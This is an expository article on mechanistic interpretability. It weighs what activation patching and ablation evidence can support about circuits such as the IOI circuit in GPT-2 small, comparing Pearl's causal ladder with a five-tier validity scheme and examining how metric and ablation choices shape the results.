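# How strong a claim about a neural network circuit its causal evidence supports

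## Circuits, interventions and the example used throughout

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to reverse-engineer trained neural networks to explain what computation inside a model produced a given output. In language models, much of this work is a search for circuits. A circuit is a small set of the model's components, with the connections between them, that researchers believe is responsible for some behaviour. A component is any part of the model they can intervene on. Researchers find and test circuits mostly by changing a component's activity while the model runs and measuring the effect on the model's answer.

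Suppose the component in such an experiment is an attention head and the intervention is patching. The researcher can report the result as "patching this head changed the answer on these prompts" or as "this head is the mechanism for this behaviour". The first sentence describes the measurement. The second also implies that the head does a particular job, that it does this job on untested prompts, and that no other set of components would explain the behaviour equally well, none of which follows from the measurement. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) state in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a patching result supports claims about the model only on the set of prompts that produced it.

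### What a circuit is made of

Most modern language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit, as a candidate for the next token. Raising one token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7. Circuit research studies what happens between the input and these scores, mostly using the description in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token position has a vector, the residual stream, which starts as a numerical encoding of the token. Components in each layer read from this vector and add their output back into it. The residual stream is only a running sum, which a final matrix turns into logits.

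Attention heads move information between positions. At a given position, a head assigns a weight to each token so far (its attention pattern) and copies in a transformed mixture of what it reads there. Its query and key inputs determine where it reads from, and its value input determines what it copies. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) block works on each position separately, so it can transform information that is already there but cannot fetch any from another position. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block. Researchers refer to its 144 heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

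Since every component adds to the same running sum, a component in layer 9 can directly read what a head in layer 2 wrote. Researchers can therefore draw the model as a graph, with components as nodes and an arrow, or edge, from each component to the later ones that can read its output. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* that the researcher has to choose how detailed this graph is. A node can be a whole head or MLP block, one of a head's three inputs, a single neuron, or a head at a single token position. At the level of detail they used, the graph of GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges.

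A circuit is a subgraph of this graph, but papers define the term differently. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a subgraph "responsible for some behavior". *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task, and acknowledges that what counts as a circuit then depends on the method. Recovery is the result of an experiment in which someone has disabled the rest of the model, whereas calling a subgraph responsible for a behavior is a claim about how the intact model works. It is easy to show that a subgraph recovers performance and then describe it as responsible for the behavior.

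### Patching and ablation

The field's standard example is indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct continuation is "Mary". John, the subject, appears twice, and Mary, the indirect object, appears once. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" changes the correct continuation to "John".

Activation patching uses a pair like this. A component's activation is its numerical output on a particular prompt, and the method transplants it from one prompt to the other. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, lay it out as three runs:

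1. In the clean run, the model processes the first prompt, and the researcher stores its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the second prompt, and the researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the second prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the stored clean one. Everything after that component runs as usual on the altered input.

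To score the result one needs a metric. For IOI it is usually the logit difference (LD), the logit of the clean prompt's answer minus the logit of the other name, here Mary minus John. Zhang and Nanda scale the patching effect by the gap between the first two runs:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the logit difference were 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one, and patching in a head's clean activation brought it from −3 to 0, the effect would be 0.5, meaning that the patch restored half of the behaviour.

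Patching a clean activation into a corrupted run is called denoising. Noising patches a corrupted activation into a clean run to see what it disrupts. Both detect only components whose activity differs between the two prompts. The two sentences about Mary and John share their names and grammar, so patching a head that does the same thing on both (for example, one that signals that a person's name should come next) has no effect, even if the model's output depends heavily on that head.

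Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero, to its average over a set of prompts, or to its value on a random prompt, so it needs no matched prompt. Path patching is narrower than ablation or ordinary patching because it replaces only the signal that one component sends to another, which tests the connection between them rather than a whole component. Wang and colleagues introduced it for their work on IOI. According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) then extended it to any number of paths.

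### The IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues

When the IOI paper appeared, interpretability researcher Neel Nanda called it "maybe the third example of a well understood circuit in a real model" in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*. Most arguments about circuit evidence trace back to the paper, and later work has both built on its circuit and disputed it.

Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates, each usable with the two names in either order, and filled them with common first names, places and objects. Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and ranked the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time. A logit difference of 3.56 makes the indirect object about 35 times as probable as the subject. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the same model's accuracy on IOI is only about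 80%, presumably because it counts an answer as correct only if it ranks above every other token, not just the other name.

Wang and colleagues claim that GPT-2 small solves the task with a simple algorithm (find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, output the other) and that 26 of its 144 heads carry this out. They found the heads by working backwards from the logits. For the corrupted side of each pair, they used sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to", in which no name is the right answer. They path-patched every head's direct connection to the logits and kept the few heads with a large effect, then looked for the heads that fed into those, and so on towards the input.

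Three heads stood out at the first step because patching them lowered the logit difference sharply. On average they put 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. To check that they really copy names, the researchers passed name tokens through the heads' weight matrices and counted how often the same name came out among the top five tokens. It did in more than 95% of cases, against less than 20% for an average head. They named these the Name Mover heads. The full list, from input to output, has seven classes:

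| Class | Heads | Claimed role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Give the same signal by another route, using the output of the Previous Token heads |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last token, turn the Name Movers' attention away from "John" |
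| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name and raise its logit |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Raise the right name's logit once the Name Movers are gone |

Wang and colleagues found the last class unexpectedly. When they ablated all three Name Movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads made up for the loss. They included in the class the eight heads with the largest effect after this ablation, a cut-off they call arbitrary. Only four of the eight closely resemble the original Name Movers.

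The evidence for the role labels is uneven in other places too. The paper lists weight checks for the Duplicate Token and Induction heads that its authors did not have time to run. It also does not explain how the Induction heads come to signal a position, which differs from the function earlier work had described for them.

### How the paper tested its own circuit

Finding heads one at a time does not show that they do the task together. Wang and colleagues therefore ablated every head outside the circuit and compared the average logit difference of the remaining circuit, F(C), with that of the full model, F(M) = 3.56. They replaced each ablated head's output with its average over three-name sentences from the same template. This keeps whatever is constant across those sentences, including the grammar, and removes the information about which name repeats.

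They also left every MLP block running, so "the circuit alone" means 26 heads plus all twelve MLP blocks. In the full model, ablating every MLP block except the first lowers the logit difference to −1.1, which means the model prefers the wrong name.

The first of the paper's three criteria is faithfulness, the gap |F(M) − F(C)|. The gap was 0.46, or 13% of the model's score of 3.56, which is why the circuit is often said to achieve 87% of the model's performance.

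Faithfulness cannot detect a missing duplicate. Imagine a model with two identical circuits side by side, either of which is enough for the task. A researcher who found only one of them would measure perfect faithfulness and have half of the mechanism. Completeness, the second criterion, is meant to catch this. Remove the same set of heads K from the circuit and from the full model, and the two should still perform alike:

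$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \text{ should be small for every } K \subseteq C$$

Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to try, so the researchers tested only some of them. Removing random subsets or one whole class at a time gave small gaps. A greedy search, which built K step by step from the heads whose removal mattered most, found sets with much larger gaps, up to 3.09. This is 87% of the original logit difference, which matches the earlier percentage only by coincidence. The sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers had no explanation for them. They acknowledged that the circuit fails the most challenging tests.

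Minimality requires that the circuit contain no unnecessary heads. A head passes if, for some set K of other heads, removing it along with K changes the performance compared with removing K alone. Every head passed, with a change of at least 1% of the original logit difference. The test is weak, since the experimenter may pick a different K for each head, and the paper acknowledges that some heads contribute little.

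As a baseline, Wang and colleagues assembled a naive circuit of 13 heads, half as many as the full circuit. It left out the Backup and Negative heads and the less clear-cut members of two other classes. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, so anyone choosing by faithfulness alone would have picked the circuit without the Backup heads. Tests that removed random subsets or whole classes of heads showed that the naive circuit was incomplete, while the full circuit passed them. The two circuits did about equally badly under the greedy search.

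Another test checked a prediction drawn from the circuit. If the model works by detecting the repeated name, then repeating the other name as well should cause more errors. Inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause cut the mean logit difference to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name on 23.4% of prompts. Mentioning John a third time instead left that figure at 0.4%. These results matched the prediction, although the authors admit that someone could have thought of the same trick without knowing the circuit.

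All of this evidence comes from a single task. Wang and colleagues did not measure how removing the 26 heads affects other behaviours, though they saw signs that the heads take part in some. On repeated sequences of random tokens, most of the Name Movers, including the Backup and Negative ones, also affected the next-token prediction. Circuit papers usually test whether removing the circuit damages the behaviour (necessity) and whether the circuit is enough to produce it (sufficiency). Li and Subramani (2026) argue in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that a circuit can pass both tests without being specific to its task.

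## Scales for the strength of a circuit claim

If a circuit can be necessary and sufficient for a task without being specific to it, saying that causal evidence supports the circuit leaves open how strong the support is. Researchers have proposed several scales for rating that strength. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the causal ladder for causal questions in general. It sorts claims by the kind of evidence they need. The website Mechanistic Validity sorts circuit claims into five tiers by the tests they have passed. The two scales conflict over when a component counts as necessary.

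### Pearl's ladder

The rungs of the ladder are association, intervention and counterfactual. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply them to interpretability in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, using refusal (a model declining a harmful request) as their example. Let $x$ be the prompt, $h$ the activations at some layer, and $y$ the response, which is either refusal or compliance.

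At the rung of association, researchers only observe. They run the model on many prompts, note which ones it refuses, and check whether the activations help predict refusal:

$$p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$$

The usual way to test whether refusal is decodable from a layer is to train a probe, a small classifier, on the layer's activations. Even if the probe predicts refusal accurately, the model may not represent refusal there and the layer may not compute it, because activations can carry information that nothing later in the model uses.

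Intervention means setting the activations to a chosen value $\tilde h$, letting the rest of the model run as usual, and comparing the result with the model's normal behaviour:

$$p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h)) \quad \text{against} \quad p(y)$$

The *do* marks a value the experimenter imposed. If the refusal rate changes, the researchers can claim that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not yet that they have found the refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold on new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusal).

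Activation patching and ablation belong on this rung. Joshi and colleagues discuss head 9.6, one of the Name Movers in the IOI circuit. If patching this head changes the model's answer, the head contributes causally to IOI behaviour under that intervention, but that does not make it "the IOI mechanism".

A counterfactual question is about one run that has already happened. For example, if the model complied with a harmful prompt $x_0$, we can ask whether it would have refused had its activations been different, that is, whether $y_{h \leftarrow \tilde h}(x_0)$ is a refusal. A positive answer supports a claim about that run only. The ladder ranks questions by what it takes to answer them, so a counterfactual claim can be much narrower than an interventional one even though it is on a higher rung.

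Pearl's method for answering counterfactual questions has three steps. Abduction infers the hidden background factors from what happened, action changes the variable of interest, and prediction recomputes the outcome with those background factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues work through the steps with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a model completes with "Paris", and ask what the model would have output had its layer-5 activations come from "The Colosseum is in". They argue that patching performs only the action step, and that the other two require a structural causal model, an explicit account of which variables influence which.

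Their general rule is that evidence from one rung does not license claims on the rung above.

### Estimands and identifiability

An experiment on the right rung can still fail to answer the question. To check, one has to state the estimand, the exact quantity that would answer it. An estimand for the IOI circuit might be the average drop in logit difference, over prompts from the paper's 15 templates, when the three Name Movers' outputs are replaced with their averages. Changing the metric, the prompts or the kind of ablation changes the estimand and could change the resulting number.

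An estimand is identifiable if the available evidence rules out every rival answer. Often the evidence leaves a set of explanations that fit it equally well, which Joshi and colleagues call an equivalence class. They give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at the filings, weighing them or picking them up won't distinguish them, but using a magnet will. Likewise, what a researcher can identify inside a model depends on which interactions they have tried.

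In the refusal example, suppose the estimand is the effect of one layer's activations on refusal, and the only evidence is an accurate probe. An earlier layer might encode a different concept that influences both these activations and refusal. The probe would then be just as accurate even if the probed layer had no effect on refusal, so the evidence does not identify the estimand. Intervening on the probed layer would distinguish an effect from no effect.

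Joshi and colleagues name two ways in which a claim can outrun its evidence:

- A rung mismatch occurs when the evidence comes from a lower rung than the claim, as when a successful probe leads to the claim that the model "encodes" a concept.
- An identification gap occurs when the evidence is on the right rung but still fits more than one answer. A circuit search may find a subgraph whose ablation changes the behaviour. This shows that such a subgraph exists, whereas "the circuit" implies that there is only one, up to whatever differences the researchers have agreed to ignore.

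The paper is inconsistent about whether uniqueness is a matter of rungs. It annotates published claims and judges about half of them open to a stronger reading than their evidence supports. The codebook for these annotations puts "THE circuit" under the counterfactual rung, so patching evidence for a unique circuit counts as a rung mismatch. Elsewhere the paper says that uniqueness is not a matter of rungs and that the problem is evidence that has not ruled out alternatives. This second treatment seems right, because knowing what would have happened on one prompt does not exclude a second circuit.

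Lin and Liu (2026) make a similar complaint in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. They audited ten papers and found that none had a section stating the assumptions under which its evidence would identify its causal claim. The papers commonly offered a metric, such as faithfulness or an ablation effect, as causal support without stating those assumptions. Two human coders found the same pattern in a sample of 30, although the exact counts depended on the coding rules. Lin and Liu summarize their point as "Validation is not identification." For example, the naive circuit of Wang and colleagues was incomplete but still scored higher on faithfulness than their full circuit.

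### The five tiers of Mechanistic Validity

Mechanistic Validity is a framework for evaluating claims of the form "component C implements computation T in model M". Its taxonomy page is dated 16 May 2026. The site's main pages list no author, and no paper seems to accompany it, so it is best read as one anonymous proposal, not a standard the field has adopted. It borrows from older schemes, including the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill's nine considerations for judging causation (1965) and GRADE, which rates medical evidence from high to very low.

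The fullest statement of the tiers is on Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* page. Each tier requires everything below it as well:

| Tier | Minimum additional evidence | Examples on that page |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Proposed | A clearly bounded entity, a falsifiable prediction and at least one measurement | Probe results without an intervention |
| 2. Causally suggestive | Ablation changes the behaviour more than ablating a random set of the same size does; the absolute effect is large enough to matter; the claim is stated at a level that fits the evidence | The IOI circuit; most published circuits |
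| 3. Mechanistically supported | Sufficiency within a stated tolerance; specificity; replication across at least two of prompt templates, ablation methods and random seeds; a reliable metric, compared with a published reference point | The Greater-Than circuit; copy suppression |
| 4. Triangulated | Agreement between methods with different assumptions; overlap between circuits from different discovery procedures; success on two new prompt distributions or two model sizes; three testable predictions, at least two of them confirmed by different methods | Induction heads |
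| 5. Validated (within scope) | Every component's function known; a new quantitative prediction confirmed; limits of the claim stated and tested; good coverage of a representative sample; all five kinds of validity satisfied | Modular addition in a toy transformer |

The Greater-Than circuit compares years. In copy suppression, heads make the model less likely to predict a token that it would otherwise wrongly copy from earlier in the text. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. For modular addition, researchers trained a one-layer transformer on that task alone and found that its weights implement an algorithm based on Fourier transforms. The modular-addition entry on Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 5* page gives an example of testing a limit, because the mechanism fails on multiplication, which is outside the stated scope.

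The five kinds of validity in the last row are separate questions about a claim. Construct validity is about whether the claimed entity is a coherent concept, and measurement validity is about whether the instrument is trustworthy. Internal validity concerns the causal role of the components, and external validity concerns whether the result holds beyond the tested conditions. Interpretive validity is about whether the evidence justifies researchers' description of the mechanism.

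Each kind of validity limits the tier a claim can reach, and the claim gets the lowest of these limits. A claim with strong causal results therefore stays at Proposed if the metric behind them is unreliable. A claim moves up only once it meets every requirement of the next tier, and new evidence can move it down.

Two further verdicts are not part of the sequence. Underdetermined means that several accounts fit the evidence about equally well. The example is a circuit that completes docstrings, the descriptions programmers write inside Python functions. The circuit may track which variable name belongs to which argument, or just copy from a fixed position. According to the site, nobody has tested it on prompts where the two accounts would differ. Disconfirmed means that there is evidence against the claim, because a prediction failed, the effect was an artefact of the measurement, or the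 thing the claim names turned out not to be separable.

The site's descriptions of individual papers need checking. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 2* page puts the IOI circuit in the second tier on the grounds that its necessity is established but later work has challenged its sufficiency. But the 87% from Wang and colleagues is evidence of sufficiency, and the site's case study lists necessity and sufficiency as the circuit's strongest points on internal validity, with specificity among the weakest. The second tier is still reasonable, because Wang and colleagues did not test specificity.

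The sample verdict for the same circuit also contains doubtful figures. It lists a 0.73 reduction in logit difference from ablating the circuit's heads, against 0.12 for a random set, and an absolute effect of 2.1 logits. If 0.73 is in logits, it is inconsistent with the 2.1. If it is a proportion, the full model's logit difference must have been about 2.9, but Wang and colleagues measured 3.56. The verdict covers only one of the two name orders they used, which might explain the difference, but it cites no source, so it is safer to treat the numbers as an illustration of the format.

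The site's pages are also inconsistent. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies* page puts the Greater-Than circuit and copy suppression in the second tier, not the third. It also puts the docstring circuit in the second tier, although that circuit is used elsewhere as the example of an underdetermined claim. According to the page *The Five Validity Types*, Triangulated ranks below Mechanistically supported, and no published paper has reached Validated, which contradicts the placement of modular addition in that tier. The *Verdict Anatomy* page requires only partial evidence of specificity for the third tier, a lower standard than elsewhere.

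### Necessary on average, or for one prompt

The tier scheme and Joshi and colleagues contradict each other about necessity, if they use the word in the same sense. The tier scheme puts a claim about necessity in the second tier and requires only an ablation with a random control to support it. Joshi and colleagues place necessity on the counterfactual rung and say that interventional evidence cannot establish it. Their codebook lists the step from "ablation" to "necessary" as a one-rung gap.

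They are not using it in the same sense. Let $m(x)$ be the model's score on prompt $x$, and let $S \leftarrow a$ mean that the researchers have replaced the activations of components $S$ with some value $a$. The tier scheme asks for necessity on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[m(x) - m_{S \leftarrow a}(x)\right] > 0$$

with a drop that is also larger than the one from a random set. Joshi and colleagues ask about a particular prompt $x_0$:

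$$y_{S \leftarrow a}(x_0) \neq y(x_0)$$

The LessWrong post *comparing across possible worlds* frames necessity as the question of whether a behaviour would disappear if a component were different but everything around it stayed the same. This is a counterfactual question when it is about a single run, but averaging over a set of prompts makes it a question about the effect of an intervention, which ablation can be used to answer.

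An average effect can hide whether a head was necessary on individual prompts. Suppose a model favors the right name by a logit difference of 3.5 on each of 100 prompts, and ablating a head lowers that difference by 5 on 40 prompts and leaves the other 60 unchanged. The average drop is 2, and the model now prefers the wrong name on the 40 affected prompts. If the ablation instead lowers the difference by 2 on every prompt, the average drop is the same, but the model still prefers the right name every time. The head counts as necessary on average in both cases, although in the second it was not necessary for the right answer on any prompt. Effects in opposite directions could also cancel out, so a head that decides many individual answers could have an average effect near zero.

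Joshi and colleagues say that single-prompt necessity needs a structural model specifying what is held fixed. That is clearly so in medicine, where nobody can treat a patient and then leave the same patient untreated. A transformer is an easier case because researchers can rerun it on the same prompt with the same weights, and if they switch off random sampling, nothing hidden differs between the two runs. They can then compute the counterfactual output for a precisely specified change to the activations. Joshi and colleagues leave open the question of when patching coincides with a true counterfactual.

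Rerunning the prompt "without this head" can mean setting the head to zero or to its average, and the two may give different answers. A counterfactual about a concept is even harder to evaluate. To find out what the model would have answered without the information that "John" occurs twice, researchers have to identify which activations carry that information, and they could be wrong.

A model can use a component that isn't necessary in either sense. It uses the Name Movers, for example, but the Backup heads make up for nearly all of their loss. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a redundant pathway can make a part dispensable under ablation even though the model uses it. The tier scheme requires evidence of necessity for any claim above the first tier, so a claim about the three Name Movers alone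 might not get past that tier, even though the model uses them.

The codebook of Joshi and colleagues uses "necessary" in a stronger sense, giving "No alternative achieves same behaviour" as the sample result of a necessity test. That is a claim about uniqueness, which no number of successful ablations of a single circuit could establish. In their discussion of patching, "sufficient" means that intervening on some components is enough to shift the output, whereas in most circuit papers it means that the circuit can produce the behaviour with the rest of the model ablated.

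### What a single label hides

Both scales rank claims in a single order, but a circuit claim usually has several parts that need separate evidence. The basic claim is that certain components are involved in a behaviour and are connected in a certain way. Often it also implies that no other set of components would explain the behaviour equally well, that each component has the function its name suggests, and that all this holds over some range of prompts, tasks and models. The evidence can be strong for one of these parts and missing for another.

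The IOI circuit is a typical case of uneven evidence. Path patching gave direct evidence for many of its connections, and the weight check on the Name Movers supports the claim that they copy names. But the circuit did badly under the greedy search for missing parts, and the experiments covered only one task. The label "causally suggestive" does not convey this unevenness. The site puts seven of its case studies in that tier, and its comments show how much they differ. It describes specificity as untested for the IOI circuit and as unusually clean for copy suppression. The docstring circuit's function is unclear, because nobody knows which of two computations it performs. Successor heads, which handle ordered sequences, have evidence from several domains, so their scope is better supported than their tier suggests.

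Mechanistic Validity's *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens* accounts for some of this by separating a component's identity from its role. The claim that head 9.9 is in the IOI circuit is different from the claim that it is a name mover, and an ablation supports only the first. The page also treats some combinations of evidence and claim as category errors. For example, ablation tests whether a component is needed, so no amount of ablation can show what the component represents.

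The dimensions partly depend on each other. A connection between two heads cannot matter to a behaviour that involves neither head, and there is little point in asking how far a result generalises before anyone has established it. Even so, more evidence on one dimension does not make up for a lack of evidence on another.

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) examines claims that a model has causal access to a cue that changed its decision. In the three main models, every apparent positive result failed its control. Researchers could locate internal structure related to the cue and recover information about the cue from it. These results looked like converging evidence, but each kind needed its own control, matched to the specific variable in the claim. A later extension produced one result that passed its control, but only on a single measure in one model, and an imbalance in the size of the interventions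 weakened that result.

Other evaluation schemes keep the dimensions separate from the start. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses separate metrics for attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) tests whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, contains the components responsible for it, and is minimal. It examined six circuits. The synthetic ones, which researchers had hard-coded into a model, matched the ideal, while those discovered in trained transformers met the criteria only to varying degrees.

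### Tiers or scores

Mechanistic Validity argues for tiers mainly by comparing them with a single overall score. A figure such as 0.73 for "validity" would suggest more precision than anyone has, and it would hide why a claim fell short. Two circuits could get the same score, one because its metric is unreliable and the other because nobody has tried it on new prompts, even though these problems have different remedies. Each tier comes with a list of what the next one requires, so researchers can see what experiment to run next. The site also calls for every label to appear with the claim's strongest and weakest evidence, its main gap and its scope.

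That is a good argument against an overall score, but it doesn't apply to numbers that measure one thing. "Ablating these heads lowered the logit difference by this much on these prompts, with this margin of error" is more precise than any tier, and the scheme requires such figures in its second tier. *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (Bugaud, 2026) proposes a procedure built around quantified confidence. Researchers would register a prediction before generating the test data and check it blind on models they had held back. They would then intervene with controls, report effect sizes, and test whether the claim generalises.

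The tiers also depend on judgements that are not apparent from their names. Researchers choose their own tolerance for sufficiency, and one way to show specificity is to score above 10, a round number, on a selectivity index. It is also not obvious that success on a second model should rank above sufficiency in the first, since the two address different questions. The site's inconsistent placements suggest that even people who know the scheme well may apply it differently from one case to the next. The site says it does not rank circuits, but it lists its case studies from the strongest claims to the weakest.

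Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2025), set out formal axioms for a valid interpretation instead of a graded scale. The interpretation has to approximate what the network computes, and do so compositionally, so that the accounts of the parts combine into an account of the whole. They applied the axioms to the modular-addition analysis from the fifth tier and to a transformer trained on a logic problem called 2-SAT.

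Lamsiyah and colleagues keep the grades but use a separate scale for each kind of claim. They study sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that are active only occasionally, but the same approach applies to circuits. For a claim that a feature has a role in a mechanism, a change in behaviour without adequate controls is weak evidence. A targeted intervention with the predicted effect is moderate evidence, and stronger evidence requires testing alternative pathways or the dependencies within the circuit. Claims that a feature is useful for controlling the model have their own scale, and a feature can rate highly on it even if the account of its mechanism is wrong.

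## What patching and ablation measure

All of these schemes rely on measuring how far a model's output moves when researchers replace or remove part of the model. The researchers first choose the metric, the corrupted prompt, the direction of the patch and, in an ablation, the value that replaces the component. These choices affect the size of the measured effect and sometimes its sign. Most of them enter into the normalised patching effect, which is the patched score minus the corrupted score, divided by the clean score minus the corrupted score. This effect is 0 when the patch changes nothing and 1 when it restores the full clean score. It can also be negative, for example when the patched component is a Negative Name Mover.

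Some researchers score whole circuits in the same way. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines faithfulness as

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $m(C)$ is the score of the circuit alone, $m(M)$ that of the full model and $m(\emptyset)$ that of the model with everything ablated. The 87% for the IOI circuit is a simpler ratio with nothing subtracted. If the full model scored 4, the circuit 3 and the fully ablated model 1, the circuit would be 75% faithful by the simple ratio and 67% by the normalised one.

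### The metric and the corrupted prompt

In 2023, Zhang and Nanda tested how much the choice of metric matters by patching every head of GPT-2 small on IOI prompts. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. They detected both Negative Name Movers using logit difference, but missed one of them, head 11.10, using the probability of the right name. The corruption had already cut that probability to 0.03 on average, so patching could lower it by at most 0.03, and detection required a drop of 0.027. When the corrupted prompt contained three unrelated names, the probability started at 0.0005, and they missed both heads using it. Logit difference has no such floor and could still detect them.

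Measuring effects in probability also distorts their size. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy is worse for partial effects, because it misses a head's contribution unless patching that head switches the model to the right answer.

Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference most, but it can produce false positives. On the corrupted prompt, the model usually gives the wrong name a higher logit, so a patch that simply breaks the model will bring the two logits closer together and look like a partial recovery. If the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one, a patch that breaks the model so that both names get equal logits has an effect of 0.5, the same as patching a head that restores half of the behaviour. They therefore recommend checking each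 answer's logit separately.

The corrupted prompt determines which information patching can trace. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", changing the second "John" to "Mary" changes the indirect object from Mary to John and its position from first to second. Swapping the two names throughout changes only the name, because the indirect object still comes first. Zhang and Nanda detected one of the three Name Movers when they replaced just the repeated name, but almost every variant of the method found all three when they replaced the first two names with random ones.

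Another method adds random noise to the encoding of the key words instead of using a second prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger model, and found that noise made the most important MLP layers look two to five times as important as word replacement did. On IOI, noise made head 0.10 look harmful, although it helps with the task. Noise also disrupted the Name Movers. They normally put 0.58 of their attention on the indirect object, but with noise they split it between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Zhang and Nanda recommended replacing words where possible, and by 2024 Heimersheim and Nanda reported that few people still used noise.

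### Noising and denoising with two heads

Suppose two heads, A and B, pass information to a later component that produces the answer. The logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The researcher patches only head A, first by noising (putting its corrupted activation into the clean run) and then by denoising (putting its clean activation into the corrupted run).

| How the model uses the heads | Noising A | Denoising A |
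|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | 4 → 4 | 0 → 4 |
| The model needs both | 4 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Each head adds 2 | 4 → 2 | 0 → 2 |

If either head is enough, noising A does nothing because B still supplies the information, while denoising A recovers the behaviour fully, with an effect of (4 − 0)/(4 − 0) = 1. If the model needs both heads, noising A destroys the behaviour, and denoising A restores none of it because B is still corrupted. The two directions agree only in the third case. Whenever the loss from noising differs from the gain from denoising, the head's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model, so it is worth running both tests.

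The first two cases follow an example by Heimersheim and Nanda, who conclude that noising tests whether an activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour and denoising tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore it. Neither result implies the other. Each result also holds only against the background used in the test, since noising leaves everything else clean and denoising leaves everything else corrupted.

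Short explanations of patching often leave out this distinction. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, describes a denoising experiment and tells readers that if the output doesn't change, the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. But in the second row of the table, head A carries relevant information and denoising it changes nothing. Mechanistic Validity's *Causal Evidence* page pairs ablation with necessity and patching with sufficiency. The second pairing is right for denoising, but noising is also a form of patching, and it tests necessity.

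Trained models probably contain mixtures of these cases. Zhang and Nanda denoised several neighbouring MLP layers of GPT-2 XL at once and compared the result with the sum of the single-layer effects. The two would be equal if the layers' effects were additive, but the highest joint effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the highest sum for groups of 3, 5 and 10 layers. The experiment doesn't show whether this is because the layers partly depend on each other, as in the second row, or because patching them together stops corrupted information from passing between them. Zhang and Nanda tested only denoising and left a comparison with noising to later work.

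"Sufficient to restore" is also a weaker finding than it sounds, because a component's clean activation already contains the results of everything before it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, so an experimenter who used only denoising would miss the head, even though the intact model depends on it. Denoising finds a cross-section of the circuit, a place through which all the relevant information passes. In the extreme case, patching the whole residual stream after the last layer restores any answer but doesn't show how the model computed it.

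### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Zero, mean and resample ablation replace an activation with zero, an average, or a value from another prompt, respectively. Noising is resample ablation with a chosen corrupted prompt. Li and Subramani also mention optimal ablation, which uses the constant that least damages the model's predictions. All of these methods can put the model into a state that it never reaches on ordinary text.

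Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero, a value with no special meaning in the model. Li and Subramani use it for their main experiments but call the value arbitrary, and they repeat those experiments with mean ablation as a check. A component's output may include roughly the same vector on every prompt, and later layers may rely on that vector. Zeroing the component removes this constant part along with anything specific to the task.

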